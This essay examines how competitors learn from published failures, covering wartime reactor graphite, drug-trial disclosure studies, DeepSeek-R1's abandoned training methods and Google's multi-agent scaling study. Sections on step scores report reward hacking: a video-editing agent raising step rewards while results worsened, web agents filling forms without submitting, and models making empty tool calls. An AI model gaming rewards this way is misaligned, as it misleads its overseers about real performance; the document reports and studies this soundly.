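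Even the Americans barely succeeded with graphite. In the winter of 1941–42 they learned that the Speer company was using unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania refinery. A test in May 1942 showed that a reactor of this graphite would produce 0.995 neutrons for every one in the previous generation, just short of the 1 needed to sustain a chain reaction. National Carbon then made still purer graphite under the highest wartime priority, and Fermi's reactor ran on December 2.

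Other evidence suggests the Germans gave up too easily. In March 1940 Georg Joos had reported that carbon from sugar contained almost no boron, and proposed having a few kilograms made for tests, though a reactor required hundreds of tons. After the war, a former director of Siemens Plania wrote to Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that it probably could have, had the authorities been interested enough. Park and colleagues suspect the director had in mind a hotter furnace, which drives off most other impurities but leaves the boron.

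Both sides have used the same calculation. In *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944*, Koester (1980) calculated the dimensions of a reactor built from Bothe's graphite and concluded that Germany could have built one. Koester, a former student of Bothe, was defending the quality of the experiment. Park and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that such a reactor would have been impractically large.

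The army's review shows that the measurement was a factor in the decision. It quotes Bothe's 7.5 millibarns and states that no carbon reactor is possible with that value, then discusses the problem of purity. It is uncertain whether a correct value in early 1941 would have led anyone to look harder for pure carbon. By the time the army considered the question, it wanted only projects that would produce results soon, and a year in which graphite work could have been done had passed.

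Hanle's report of March 1942 suggests how that year was lost. He described a more accurate way to measure the boron, but added that it would be worth doing only if carbon was still under consideration. A mistaken negative result can lead researchers to abandon the right option and leave them with no reason to check the result. In the arithmetic of mistaken verdicts, a rival could recover by returning to the rejected designs once the others had failed, but the Germans were still working on heavy water when the war ended.

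## Failed drug trials and what competitors do with them

The graphite measurement is a single case, and historians can only guess what would have happened without it. Drug development provides thousands of cases. Companies test similar drugs at the same time, most of the drugs fail, and public records show when each company started and stopped testing. Economists have used those records to measure how companies react when a rival's drug fails.

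A new drug goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I checks its safety in 20 to 100 volunteers. Phase II, with up to several hundred patients, is the first real test of whether the drug works, and at most about a third of drugs pass it. Phase III compares the drug with existing treatments in as many as 3,000 patients.

A company that learns its drug does not work has a reason to keep quiet, because a rival that keeps testing the same idea is not working on a better one. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025) found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that, before 2017, companies published the results of 85% of their successful phase II trials within two years of completion, but only 60% of the unsuccessful ones. Rivalry may not explain the whole gap, since companies may also want to avoid alarming investors.

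### Why a company hides a dead end

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models this secrecy mathematically, with two firms competing on two lines of research. The safe line leads to a modest product, worth π to the firm that finishes first. The risky line leads either to a much more valuable product, worth Π, or to a dead end. Both firms start on the risky line and give it the same probability μ₀ of being good. Each firm has a constant chance per month of finding out whether it is, and that chance is higher for one firm than for the other. A firm that leaves a line cannot return to it.

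Firms patent their successes, so each firm can see what its rival has achieved, but not the rival's dead ends or which line of research it is working on. A firm that reaches a dead end moves to the safe line and doesn't tell its rival, because a rival that knew would move there too and might develop the safe product first. The rival therefore keeps working on a line that cannot succeed.

Secrecy also causes a less obvious loss. If the rival had found the valuable product, everyone would know. The longer a firm hears nothing, the more likely it is that the rival has reached a dead end and left. A rival stays silent for t months in either of two cases. It may have had no answer yet, which has probability e^(−λt), where λ is its monthly rate of getting answers. Or the line may be bad and the rival may have found that out but finished nothing since, which has probability λt·e^(−λt) on a bad line.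 Bayes' rule then gives the firm's belief that the line is good:

μ(t) = μ₀ / (1 + (1 − μ₀)λt)

In the 2013 working version of the article, Akcigit and Liu give an example using drug industry figures. The risky line has a one in six chance of being good, and the faster firm's λ is 0.065. After 36 months of silence from its rival, the slower firm puts the chance at only 5.6% and gives up the line, even though it may be good and the rival may still be working on it. The faster firm keeps going until it has its own answer, because it can infer less from a slower rival's silence. If a firm patents the safe product during those 36 months, its rival can infer that the risky line is a dead end, so a company's next move can reveal a negative result it has hidden.

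In the example, the valuable product is worth $1.4 billion and the safe one $87 million. Firms that shared everything would need 11 years of combined research for each valuable drug, at a cost of $382 million, while firms that hide their dead ends need 14.9 years and $499 million. A firm that repeats a dead end its rival has already found wastes an average of 9.6 months if it is the slower firm and 11.4 months if it is the faster one.

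Akcigit and Liu also vary how much profit the safe line offers. Even if the winner would clear only $1 after costs, the firms together lose $19.3 million, or 12% of what they could earn by cooperating. Almost all of this loss comes from repeating a rival's dead ends. A firm that would lose even $1 by disclosing a dead end prefers to stay silent, however much its silence costs the rival. This holds only if the firm has no other reason to disclose, and in practice a scientist's wish to publish would easily outweigh $1.

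Akcigit and Liu propose a scheme in which both firms leave deposits with a mediator, and the first to report a dead end receives a payment from its rival's deposit. The payments must make firms better off reporting at once than waiting, and better off staying in the scheme than leaving with the secret. Both firms must also be willing to join. With $10 million at stake on the safe line of research, the payments would be $4.7 million for the slower firm and $1.8 million for the faster one. The slower firm needs more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line.

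The firms need a mediator because information is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge it without seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay. Akcigit and Liu do not present the scheme as practical, because the right payments depend on details such as how fast each firm works. Firms would also have to prove that they had reached a dead end. This would be especially hard with AI agents, because a test may fail only because the code had a bug.

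The model assumes that nobody notices when a firm changes direction. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) instead studies a race in which firms can see each other quit. An established firm knows more than a startup about whether an innovation is feasible. If the established firm quits early, the startup learns that its rival was pessimistic and can decide whether to go on. The established firm has less to learn from the startup. When the gap in information is large, the startup wins more often and earns more. When neither firm can see the other quit, the better-informed firm earns more. A leading company may therefore want to hide even that it has stopped. Awaya and Krishna mention a new type of television screen that Sony publicly abandoned in 2009, and other firms soon did the same.

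### Quitting after a rival's failure

In the spring of 2018, the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug, which blocked an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured how common such reactions are. He followed 10,639 phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, counting each drug-disease pair as one project. Using a method called difference-in-differences, he compared how outcomes changed for projects whose rivals had failed within the previous two quarters and for projects of the same age, in the same group of diseases, that had received no news of a rival's failure. He counted two drugs as the same technology if they acted on the same biological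 target in the same way.

| Rival project that failed | Change in the rate at which companies quit |
|---|---|
| Same technology, any disease | +23% |
| Same technology, same disease | +109% |
| Same technology, different disease | +17% |
| Different technology, same disease | No significant change |

The 23% is Krieger's own figure, but the coefficient behind it, 0.274 on a logarithmic scale, works out to about 32%.

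A company learns little about its own drug when a rival fails with a different technology, but the failure leaves it more of the market. When few other companies were developing drugs for the disease, such a failure made companies less likely to stop developing their own. Companies with drugs already in phase III did not react to phase II failures of any kind, presumably because they had better evidence of their own.

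Companies officially ended an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter, so the largest of these effects, a 109% rise, would bring the rate to about 2.5%. When Krieger also counted projects that had stalled without an announcement, the average was 4% per quarter and the pattern was much the same. On either count, more than nine in ten projects would still be running a quarter after the closest kind of rival had failed.

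Competitors had some reason to continue, because drugs that act on the same target are rarely near copies of each other. Krieger cites a review of AstraZeneca's failed projects in which about half of the safety failures in clinical trials came from the drug's intended target and half from side effects elsewhere in the body. Another company's drug for the same target would probably share the problems caused by the target but could easily avoid the other side effects.

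Similar drugs might also fail at about the same time without either company learning from the other. To check for this, Krieger looked only at young projects, including those in their first six quarters. A typical phase II trial lasts ten quarters, so most of these companies had no final results of their own. A competitor's failure with the same technology and disease still roughly doubled the rate at which they quit. The effect across diseases stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant in most of these smaller samples.

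Krieger also left out projects whose own trials were about to end, and technologies for which a drug was already on the market, in case bad news about that drug had affected every company at once. The results barely changed. He also found no increase in quitting during the three quarters before a rival's announcement. These checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation for the main result, but they cannot quite exclude it, because independent boards review results while a trial is still running and can stop it early.

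Krieger estimated the money involved by simulating the same projects as if companies did not react to rivals' failures with the same technology. In the simulation, companies ended 129 fewer projects, and their trials ran for another 1,683 quarters in total. At $13 million for a ten-quarter trial, those extra quarters would have cost $2.2 billion, which companies saved or spent elsewhere because they had learned from competitors.

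Over 18 years, this averages about $120 million a year for the whole industry. The American drug industry spent $83 billion on research and development in 2019. The estimate leaves out phase III trials and projects that companies never started. Krieger also cannot say whether the companies were right to quit. Some of the drugs they dropped might have worked, in which case the $2.2 billion includes the effects of mistaken negative results.

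Rivals' failures may also influence which projects companies start. Projects with more than the median number of competitors using the same technology were 24% more likely to end at any point in phase II. Krieger attributes this to companies taking on weaker projects when they expect rivals' results to warn them early. If so, negative results would draw companies into crowded fields, leaving fewer to explore unusual ideas.

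### How much the details matter

A company that hears only that a rival has stopped a drug project may not know why. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a 2007 American law that required companies to publish the designs and results of many trials. They counted all companies working on the same disease as rivals, whatever their technology. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend a project when its rivals suspended theirs, as if it saw an opening in the market. After the law, suspensions became about 5% more likely and companies started fewer projects.

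The change was greatest for diseases where companies, not universities, ran most of the trials. University researchers had been disclosing more since the mid-2000s, when leading medical journals began to require it, so the law added less information about the diseases they studied. Hsu and colleagues attribute the extra suspensions mainly to details of failed trials. If they are right, reporting a failure without the reason can encourage a rival that would have quit if it had known why the trial failed.

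The same law seems to have made drugs safer but slowed growth in the number of active projects. Serious harm to patients became less frequent where the law had added the most information. A company may be right to drop a project even when continuing it would have helped patients.

News that a product is dangerous may have a similar effect. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation fell by 17% in the markets affected by a large-scale disclosure of negative information about medical devices, mostly because companies reacted to information about competitors' products. The new devices companies did introduce were safer and of higher quality, but less original. Of these studies, this one examines the disclosure most like an "unsafe" verdict, and it suggests that such verdicts can deter rivals as well as attract them.

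### Waiting for rivals' results

The 2007 law did not require companies to publish results for drugs that never won approval, so it exempted a large share of the failures. Regulators also enforced the law weakly and, according to HEC Paris, imposed no fines in the first seven years. A stricter rule took effect in January 2017. It covered trials of unapproved drugs and, with some exceptions, required results within one year of a trial's completion.

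The share of unsuccessful phase II trials reported within two years rose from 60% to 75%, while the share for successful trials rose from 85% to 92%. Many of the reports on unsuccessful trials appeared around the one-year deadline, which suggests companies published them because they had to.

Companies also slowed down. The median phase II trial took about 900 days under the new rule, up from about 700. The share of phase I trials that companies followed with another trial of the same drug within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight before the rule. Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from one another's results.

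A later version of their paper explains the reasoning with a simple model. Each of two firms has a project that succeeds with probability p. With probability ρ the two projects share one outcome, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. If a firm's rival fails, the firm can succeed only if the outcomes are independent, so its chance of success falls from p to (1 − ρ)p. If the rival succeeds, the firm's chance rises to ρ + (1 − ρ)p.

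Suppose p is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5. A rival's failure cuts the firm's chance of success from 30% to 15%, and a rival's success raises it to 65%. Whether the failure saves the firm any money depends on what its own trial would cost. If success is worth $100 million, a $20 million trial is worth running at 30% but not at 15%. A $10 million trial is worth running in both cases.

With the same numbers, a firm might do better to wait. If it runs the $20 million trial now, it earns an average of $10 million. If it lets the rival go first, there is a 70% chance that the rival fails and the firm spends nothing, and a 30% chance that the rival succeeds and the firm then runs a trial worth $45 million on average. Waiting is therefore worth $13.5 million, and is the better choice unless the delay destroys more than about a quarter of that value. This assumes that the firm is certain to see the rival's result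 and that the rival's success leaves the firm's market intact.

Both firms can reason this way, and if both wait, neither learns anything. When ρ is high, the model allows outcomes where one firm goes first and the other waits, or where each starts early only some of the time. Early starts then become rarer as disclosure becomes more likely. Even when ρ is zero, firms may wait if the market has room for only one product, because they want to see whether the rival fails.

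In this example, however, the new rule would make little difference. The share of all phase II results that companies reported within two years rose from 68% to 78%. If a firm that sees no result goes ahead with its trial, the value of waiting rises only from $12.4 million to $12.7 million. That could change the decision of a firm that was nearly undecided, but the gain is small compared with 200 extra days.

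Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that other factors, such as rising costs or new ways of running trials, could explain differences between trials before and after 2017. Part of the slowdown began in 2015 and 2016, after the government had announced the rule but before it took effect. An international guideline on the conduct of trials changed at about the same time, though they consider the changes too minor to matter. They found the same pattern when they excluded data from after March 2020 to rule out effects of the pandemic.

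Their best evidence comes from universities and other sponsors outside the industry. The share of phase II results these sponsors reported within two years rose from about 20% to about 60%, yet their trials slowed down much less than the companies' trials, if at all. So the work of complying with the rule probably doesn't explain the companies' delays. After 2017, companies doing cancer research also held back more when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, as they would if they were waiting for those results. But some may have slowed down to avoid giving rivals information of their own.

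Krieger assumed that companies do not wait for rivals, because a drug's patent keeps running in the meantime. His data end in 2014, before the stricter rule, and show that the first companies to enter phase II reacted to failures at least as strongly as those that followed. The two studies can both be right if waiting became attractive only once companies could count on seeing rivals' results.

Competitors still cannot fully count on trial results being reported. Regulators can fine a company up to $10,000 a day for failing to report, but *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026) describes enforcement as practically nonexistent. *Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?*, by Capkun, Lou and colleagues, found that companies were less likely to publish their own results when more results from closely related trials were already out.

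In the model, more disclosure prevents wasteful trials but delays successful ones, so it is not always better for the public. If patients gain enough from getting a drug early, the best policy is to disclose only some of the results.

### How far AI development resembles drug trials

Krieger expects his analysis to apply in other industries where projects are uncertain and expensive, and where competitors test related ideas for an established market and can see each other's attempts and results. AI developers meet some of these conditions. They cannot be sure which agent designs will work, they compete for many of the same customers, and their designs are often similar. Two agents that use the same language model and plan in similar ways will probably share many weaknesses, which makes ρ high.

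A high ρ can still mislead competitors when it comes from a fault that laboratories share, such as the BF16 number format. One laboratory's failure then predicts another's but doesn't show that the method is bad. Drug trials guard against such errors better than most agent tests because they have hundreds of patients, a comparison group and a plan that the company registers in advance.

The cost of a test differs even more. A phase II trial takes years and costs millions of dollars, whereas a developer can often try a new agent design in days. In the example with a $100 million prize, a rival's failure would stop a firm from running its own test only if that test cost more than $15 million. Few tests of agent designs cost that much, unless they involve training a large model. For cheaper tests, a rival's failure is more likely to change the order in which a developer tries designs than to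 make the developer drop one.

A negative result about an agent may also go out of date sooner than one about a drug. A drug molecule stays the same, but an agent that failed because its language model lost track of long tasks may succeed with next year's model. Krieger leaves open how much competitors can learn when a product that combines many technologies fails, such as a smartphone or self-driving car. Agents also combine many technologies, so a rival may be unable to tell which part caused the failure.

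AI developers have no equivalent of the public register of drug trials. A company can test an agent design, abandon it and keep the failure as a trade secret, and competitors may never know the project existed. They have little reason to wait for results that will probably never appear. A law that forced developers to publish their failures would help competitors avoid some designs that don't work. But it could also slow the development of new agents if developers began waiting for each other's results, as drug companies seem to have done after 2017.

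## The failed methods DeepSeek reported with its R1 model

AI companies sometimes publish their failures, though no law requires it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a training method that worked and, more briefly, two that did not: process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search.

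A negative result about these two methods should be valuable to rivals, because both were plausible, popular and expensive to try. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, many researchers tried to guide language models with tree search, according to *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They were inspired by AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go.

### The method that worked

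DeepSeek trained its model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem and earned one reward for each correct answer and another for following the required format. The GRPO algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all follow the format, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones.

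The first model, R1-Zero, improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. R1 went through further training to fix these problems and scored 79.8% on the AIME.

### Scoring every step

A reward for the final answer gives every step of a solution the same credit, so it does not show that a 20-step solution went wrong at step 12. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a version that estimates the probability q that a step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far, and sets the reward for that step to log q. A step that is 99% likely to be correct gets a reward of about −0.01, and one that is 20% likely to be correct gets about −1.6.

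The scorer must learn from examples of good and bad steps. People can label the steps by hand, or a model can finish the solution many times from a given step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the second method, which scores a step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If 4 of 16 do, the step gets a score of 0.25.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping process reward models. First, a single step in general reasoning is hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be poor and people cannot label enough steps. Third, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model learns to raise its score without reasoning any better. Retraining the scorer also takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

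DeepSeek found process reward models good at picking the best of several finished answers and at guiding a search. But in its large-scale training, their benefit was small compared with the extra computing they required.

### Searching a tree of continuations

Monte Carlo tree search treats a solution as a path through a tree, with the problem at the root and a branch for each possible next step. The search picks a promising point, adds some next steps, follows them to see how they turn out, and uses the result to update the value of every step on the path. It repeats this many times. A standard rule called UCT chooses between steps by adding a bonus for those the search has neglected:

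UCT = Q + λ√(ln N / n)

Q is the average result of a step, n is the number of times the search has tried that step, N is the number of visits to the point the step branches from, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose λ is 1 and the search has tried one step ten times, with an average of 0.6, and the only alternative twice, with an average of 0.5. The first step scores 1.10 and the alternative scores 1.61, so the search tries the less-tried step next.

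DeepSeek tried to apply the method behind AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, board-game programs that search for good moves, train on them and then search better. It prompted its model to mark each reasoning step with a tag. A value model, which estimates how promising a partial solution is, guided the search for answers. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

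This approach ran into problems when DeepSeek scaled it up. A chess player chooses among a few dozen moves, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) at each step. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, which could leave the model stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that judged partial solutions finely enough for the language model to keep improving.

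DeepSeek's negative result covers only this use of search in training. DeepSeek reported that tree search guided by a pre-trained value model can improve a finished model's answers. In a revised version, it added that tree search could complement R1's own long reasoning. It also warned that its failures did not show that either method was incapable of producing a good reasoning model. A rival that read the report as ruling out tree search in general would have gone well beyond what DeepSeek claimed.

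### Later successes with tree search

Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft had already made a similar loop of search and training work in *rStar-Math*, which appeared on January 8, 2025, shortly before DeepSeek's report. They took a model with 7 billion parameters and a step scorer through four rounds of search and training on 747,000 mathematics problems. The system's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 58.8% to 90.0%, and it solved 53.3% of AIME problems.

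Guan and colleagues avoided several of DeepSeek's difficulties by working only on mathematics. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains, each step consists of a short explanation and some Python code, so they can check the step by running the code. Their scorer also learns which steps are better without needing an exact score for each.

So a model can improve itself repeatedly through search, which contradicts a broad reading of DeepSeek's result. This does not show that DeepSeek made a mistake, because it was training a 671-billion-parameter model and wanted a method for general reasoning, much of which no program can check.

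In September 2025, Wu and colleagues added tree search to the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, without using a value model. A program checks the answer at the end of each path, and a correct answer adds 1 to the value of the last step and less to earlier ones, such as 0.5 to the fifth step of ten. To avoid getting stuck in one part of the tree, the search compares all its unexplored ends at once. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, a record for its size, and training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than training for longer without the search.

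This result weakens DeepSeek's objection about the value model but supports its concern about scale. Wu and colleagues considered searching on every training problem infeasible, so they typically searched only on problems the model solved less than a quarter of the time.

DeepSeek may also have chosen the wrong rule for picking steps. In *Applying Tree Search Techniques to Language Models*, the blogger at2005 points to its use of UCT instead of pUCT, which also accounts for the probability the model assigns to each step. at2005 trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the results of tree search. It scored 11.3% on the number puzzle Countdown, compared with 8.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning, according to AI Paper Delta's Korean summary of the experiment. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the two methods hardly differed.

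But pUCT, the rule AlphaZero uses to select which branch to search, can fail too. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues found that an already trained model using AlphaZero-style search became less accurate on GSM8K and the arithmetic puzzle Game24 when they gave the search more compute. After they replaced pUCT and AlphaZero's random noise, more compute helped again, and the model reached 58.4% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Game24. They had not retrained the model, so a negative result from the original search would have reflected its selection rule.

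Evidence about search in finished models is mixed, though DeepSeek was optimistic about it. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes an earlier method, rStar, in which one small model searches for solutions and another checks them, with clear gains on several benchmarks. But in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi found no significant benefit when a process reward model guided the search of a 7-billion-parameter model. They used only 23 problems, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

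### Later successes with step scores

Step labels have become much easier to obtain since DeepSeek's report. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter step checker on 3,200 solutions with labels only for the final answers, as described in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. The model checks each step, then predicts whether the final answer is right, and is rewarded only if that prediction is correct. Careful checking makes the prediction more accurate, so the model learns to check steps without step labels. It performs strongly on ProcessBench, a test of judging steps in mathematical solutions.

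Reward hacking has proved harder to eliminate. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that received rewards for both its steps and its results. After the 30th update, its step rewards kept rising while its results got worse. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final edit.

The researchers solved this by gradually reducing the weight of the step rewards to zero. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, barely above the 0.559 it reached with rewards for results alone. On a fourth type, Fine Cut, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 with rewards for results alone. Step rewards can therefore help, but the gain on most of these tasks was so small that DeepSeek's doubts about the extra computation still seem reasonable.

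Another solution is to count step scores only when the final result is right. In Posterior GRPO, a model that writes code earns a reward for good reasoning only if its program works. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends something similar for agents that use websites, because an agent rewarded for each step may fill in form fields forever without submitting the form. However, a new agent has nothing to learn from under a strict version of this rule, because all of its early attempts fail. The guide therefore recommends always rewarding steps that a program can verify and applying the strict rule only once the agent sometimes succeeds.

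DeepSeek was thus too pessimistic in calling reward hacking inevitable, but developers who use learned scorers have to guard against it. *VeriGate* (2026), which combines step scores with a check of the final answer, still describes process reward models as prone to bias and reward hacking.

### Whether rivals changed course

*Search-R1*, a March 2025 paper on training models to use a search engine, shows the clearest sign of influence. Its researchers state that they avoided learned reward models "following" DeepSeek. They argue, much as DeepSeek did, that large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward and that retraining a reward model adds cost and complexity. DeepSeek's bad experience with learned reward models apparently spared them from testing one, though R1's success must also have made its choices attractive.

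Other researchers repeated the failure in *VTool-R1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images with tools. They adopted DeepSeek's reward for final answers but also tried rewarding individual steps. Penalizing incorrect tool use made the model stop using tools, while rewarding successful use led it to make tool calls that looked right but contributed nothing to its reasoning.

The most surprising change came from Microsoft. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, trained the successor to rStar-Math with rewards for final answers only, even though rStar-Math's step scorer had worked. Seven of the eight rStar-Math researchers also worked on the successor. The paper cites the large gains that R1 and another Chinese model, Kimi k1.5, had made with such rewards, and the advantage of avoiding reward hacking.

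Shang and colleagues later ran into the problem that step scores are meant to solve. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO, about 10% of the tool calls in its correct solutions contained errors, because a correct answer earned the full reward however messy the work. They had the model write 32 solutions to each problem and trained it on 16 of them, keeping the cleanest correct ones. They also published their failed attempts and, like DeepSeek, warned that the methods might still work for others.

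No developer appears to have said publicly that it abandoned process reward models or tree search because of DeepSeek's failures, and research on both continued. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) links the "significant attention" process rewards have received to the success of training on checkable answers, which R1 made famous. Researchers wanted to use process rewards to make that training more efficient.

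*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) omits some of the negative result's qualifications and presents the claim that a process reward model is unnecessary as a finding of R1. R1's success supports this claim for problems with checkable answers, but it doesn't show whether scoring individual steps would help on other problems.

### What the successful method was worth to rivals

Rivals gained far more from the method that worked than from the ones that failed. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) attributes the rise of rewards based on simple rules to R1's success and lists many studies that followed. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) says rewarding only the final answer is appealing because it is cheap and reliable. The tutorial *Mini-R1* shows how to reproduce the training on a small scale with the numbers game Countdown. However, not every apparent replication confirms the method, since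 some Qwen models improved even with random rewards.

DeepSeek also released R1 itself and several smaller models that it had trained on 800,000 examples, which it generated with R1. This gave rivals another shortcut:

| Model | Parameters | Main training method | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | Mostly rewards for final answers | 79.8% |
| rStar2-Agent | 14 billion | Rewards for final answers, with Python as a tool | 80.6% |
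| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | 32 billion | Rewards for final answers | 47.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | Examples from R1 | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | Examples from R1 | 55.5% |
| rStar-Math | 7 billion | Tree search and step scores | 53.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model that learned from R1's examples slightly outscored rStar-Math without using any search. Rivals that knew tree search could work therefore had little reason to use it for a small mathematics model when they could download an equally good one. This may better explain why rivals preferred DeepSeek's approach than DeepSeek's report that tree search failed.

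As in the earlier example of 100 designs, learning that one design works saves far more trials than learning that two fail. The gap is smaller for DeepSeek's two failed methods because they were popular, but a rival that copied the successful method would have skipped both anyway. The failures were therefore useful mainly to developers who wanted to improve on the successful method.

DeepSeek's revised report also says that reinforcement learning, the method that later produced R1, failed when the company first tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. The models made no meaningful progress on AIME problems, and they repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only after it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A competitor that had heard only about the first experiments might have dropped the method.

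This kind of training did not fail on every small model. DeepSeek later applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, which then scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

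## Google's study of when teams of AI agents do worse than one

DeepSeek's failures were about how to train a model, but researchers have also published negative results about agent designs. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT found that teams of agents sometimes did much better than a single agent and sometimes much worse, depending mainly on the task. Many developers had believed that several agents would do a job better than one, and a 2024 paper was even titled *More Agents Is All You Need*.

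### Five designs on six benchmarks

The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. A turn is one step of reasoning and response.

| Design | How it works | Average turns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% |
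| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds to reach agreement | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | A lead agent gives work to three others and combines their reports | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the others, who also exchange some messages directly | 44.3 | 45.2% |

A configuration is one model running one design on one benchmark. The researchers first tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks. They later added two benchmarks but tested only eight of the models on them, because Anthropic had retired the ninth. They tested five designs with each model on each benchmark, for a total of 260 configurations.

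Every design had the same tools and task prompts, and used about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt on average. A hybrid team spread these over 44 turns, or about 110 tokens per turn, compared with 670 for a single agent. But total computing was probably not equal. Centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they apparently used three times as many tokens in total. The extra computing makes the teams' failures stronger evidence against them, but it could also explain some of their gains.

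### Where teams failed and where they won

The percentages in brackets show the change relative to a single agent.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
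| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent (+1.7%) | Centralized (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid (−2.1%) | Independent (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid (−39.1%) | Independent (−70.0%) |

In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team spent its budget on messages about a three-step job.

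Financial analysis is easier to divide among agents. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another, and in the researchers' example it did not search widely enough.

Google's summary of the study, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), also reports, under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature", that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Readers could mistake them for counts of wrong answers and conclude that independent agents are unsafe. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% of tasks versus 53%).

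### How a failure becomes a rule

The study's findings are more useful to a rival than a blanket finding that teams of agents fail, because they specify when teams fail. A blanket finding would rule out four designs for every task. If teams fail when the steps must follow a strict order, a developer with such a task should use a single agent, and a developer whose task splits into separate parts has a reason to try a team. With only five designs to choose from, ruling out four also identifies the best one.

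The study's best-known condition is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results. The part that depends on the number of agents is

(0.040 − 0.236P) × A

where P is a single agent's success rate and A is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both in standardized units. The bracket is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents lower the predicted score.

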